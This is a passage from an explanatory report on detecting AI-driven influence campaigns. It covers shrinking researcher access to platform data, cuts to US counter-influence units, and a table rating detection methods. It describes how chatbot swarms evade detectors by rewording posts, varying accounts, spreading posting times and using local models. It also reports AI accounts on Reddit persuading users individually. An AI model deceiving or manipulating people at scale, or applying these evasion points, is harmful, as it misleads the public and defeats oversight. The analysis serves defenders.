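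Coordination analysis is designed to find this behaviour, but nobody had told the agents to hide it, and an operator would tell them to. The Telegram campaigns that evaded Antonakaki and Ioannidis's detectors did not need autonomous agents, only one vague message per channel per day.

A campaign that wants to make an opinion look popular needs many people to see it repeatedly. It can hide by making its accounts more varied and having them push the message less often, but both make the opinion look less popular. This trade-off limits swarms that imitate a crowd more than those that persuade people individually. The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit, for example, answered each person on whatever subject that person had raised, so they had no common message for software to match.

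The warning is therefore plausible, and partly confirmed for quiet campaigns, but the evidence does not yet show that swarms are evading investigators. Any that did would be the least likely to appear in published cases.

### Less data and fewer investigators

Platforms have stopped publishing some useful traces. Twitter used to show which app had sent each tweet. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) used this information to study 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. One app appeared in campaigns linked to ten countries, including Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Pote and colleagues suspect that someone was renting out a posting service, but could not check because the app no longer exists. Other operators gave their apps names that imitated well-known ones, in one case replacing a Latin "O" with an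 identical-looking Greek letter.

Adding the app to other signals improved detection modestly but consistently. X has since removed this information, made its API extremely expensive for researchers and withdrawn the archives of past operations. Researchers who saved copies can still use them, so Silva and colleagues tested a 2026 method on operations from years earlier. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) points out that without recent data from X, nobody can reliably check whether a detector still works there.

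In August 2024, Meta also closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to fewer people.

European law, by contrast, has expanded researchers' access to platform data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rules cover research on risks within the EU, so they are less useful to someone investigating a campaign in Kenya or Malaysia. They also do not give researchers the same access to AI companies' prompt records.

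The United States has closed or cut several government units that worked on foreign influence:

| Unit | Change |
|---|---|
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its authority; the department closed the successor office in April 2025 |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election disinformation staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The agency put them on leave in February 2025 |
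| Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the intelligence community | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts in August 2025 |

Critics had accused some of these units of encouraging platforms to censor Americans, and Bondi cited the risk of abuse when she disbanded the task force. But the government also gave companies leads they could not easily find themselves. An FBI tip led Facebook to Peace Data in 2020. Meta's tip about "No Bell" shows that companies can still help each other, but they cannot use spies or court orders to trace an operation's funding.

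Fewer outsiders can therefore check what the companies publish. A researcher can confirm that a tweet exists and when its author joined X, but has to trust OpenAI's claim that a particular user in Russia asked its model to write it.

### How the methods compare

The ratings below compare each method's value now with its value before chatbots. "New" means that the method exists, or that investigators adopted it, because of chatbots. Some new methods work badly.

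| Method | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding identical text | Weakened | A chatbot can reword every post, though careless operators still repeat sentences |
| Matching similar words | Weakened | Paraphrases share fewer words, especially when they contain no unusual names |
| Matching posts by meaning | New | Finds frequent messages even in two languages, but misses quiet campaigns |
| Spotting language mistakes | Weakened | Chatbots correct most of them; other translation tools still add some |
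| Finding leftover chatbot instructions | New | Very strong evidence, but rare and easy to filter out |
| Identifying the model from its style | New | Can narrow the candidates but cannot prove which model wrote a text |
| Detecting AI writing | New | Unreliable on short or edited posts, and many honest people use AI |
| Watermarks | New | Need long passages, and operators can usually avoid them with their own models |
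| Matching shared links, images and reposts | Still useful | Rewording does not hide them, but operators who need no links can drop them |
| Matching posting times | Weakened | Software can easily spread posts over several hours |
| Botometer | Weakened | Provides only past scores since it lost access to current data |
| Classifying accounts by their history | Still useful | Does not depend on text, but old or stolen accounts can fool it |
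| Measuring changes in behaviour | New | Can reveal repurposed accounts, but patterns differ between campaigns |
| Identifying the app that sent a post | Weakened | X no longer publishes this information |
| Checking creation dates, administrators' locations and old names | Still useful | Platforms record them, though operators can buy accounts and disguise locations |
| Checking domain registrations | Still useful | Reveal that a supposedly established organisation is new, but not who controls it |
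| Searching for reused images | Weakened | Generated pictures have no earlier original |
| Checking an author's past | Still useful | A chatbot cannot add a degree to a university's records |
| Matching a provider's outputs to public posts | New | Works on short posts, but only for that company's models |
| Reading operators' prompts and work reports | New | Reveal plans and chains of command, but operators exaggerate and local models leave no such records |
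| Exchanging leads | Still useful | Companies hold different evidence, but the US government now contributes less |
| Leaks and former employees | Still useful | Can expose work done on local models, but investigators cannot obtain them on demand |
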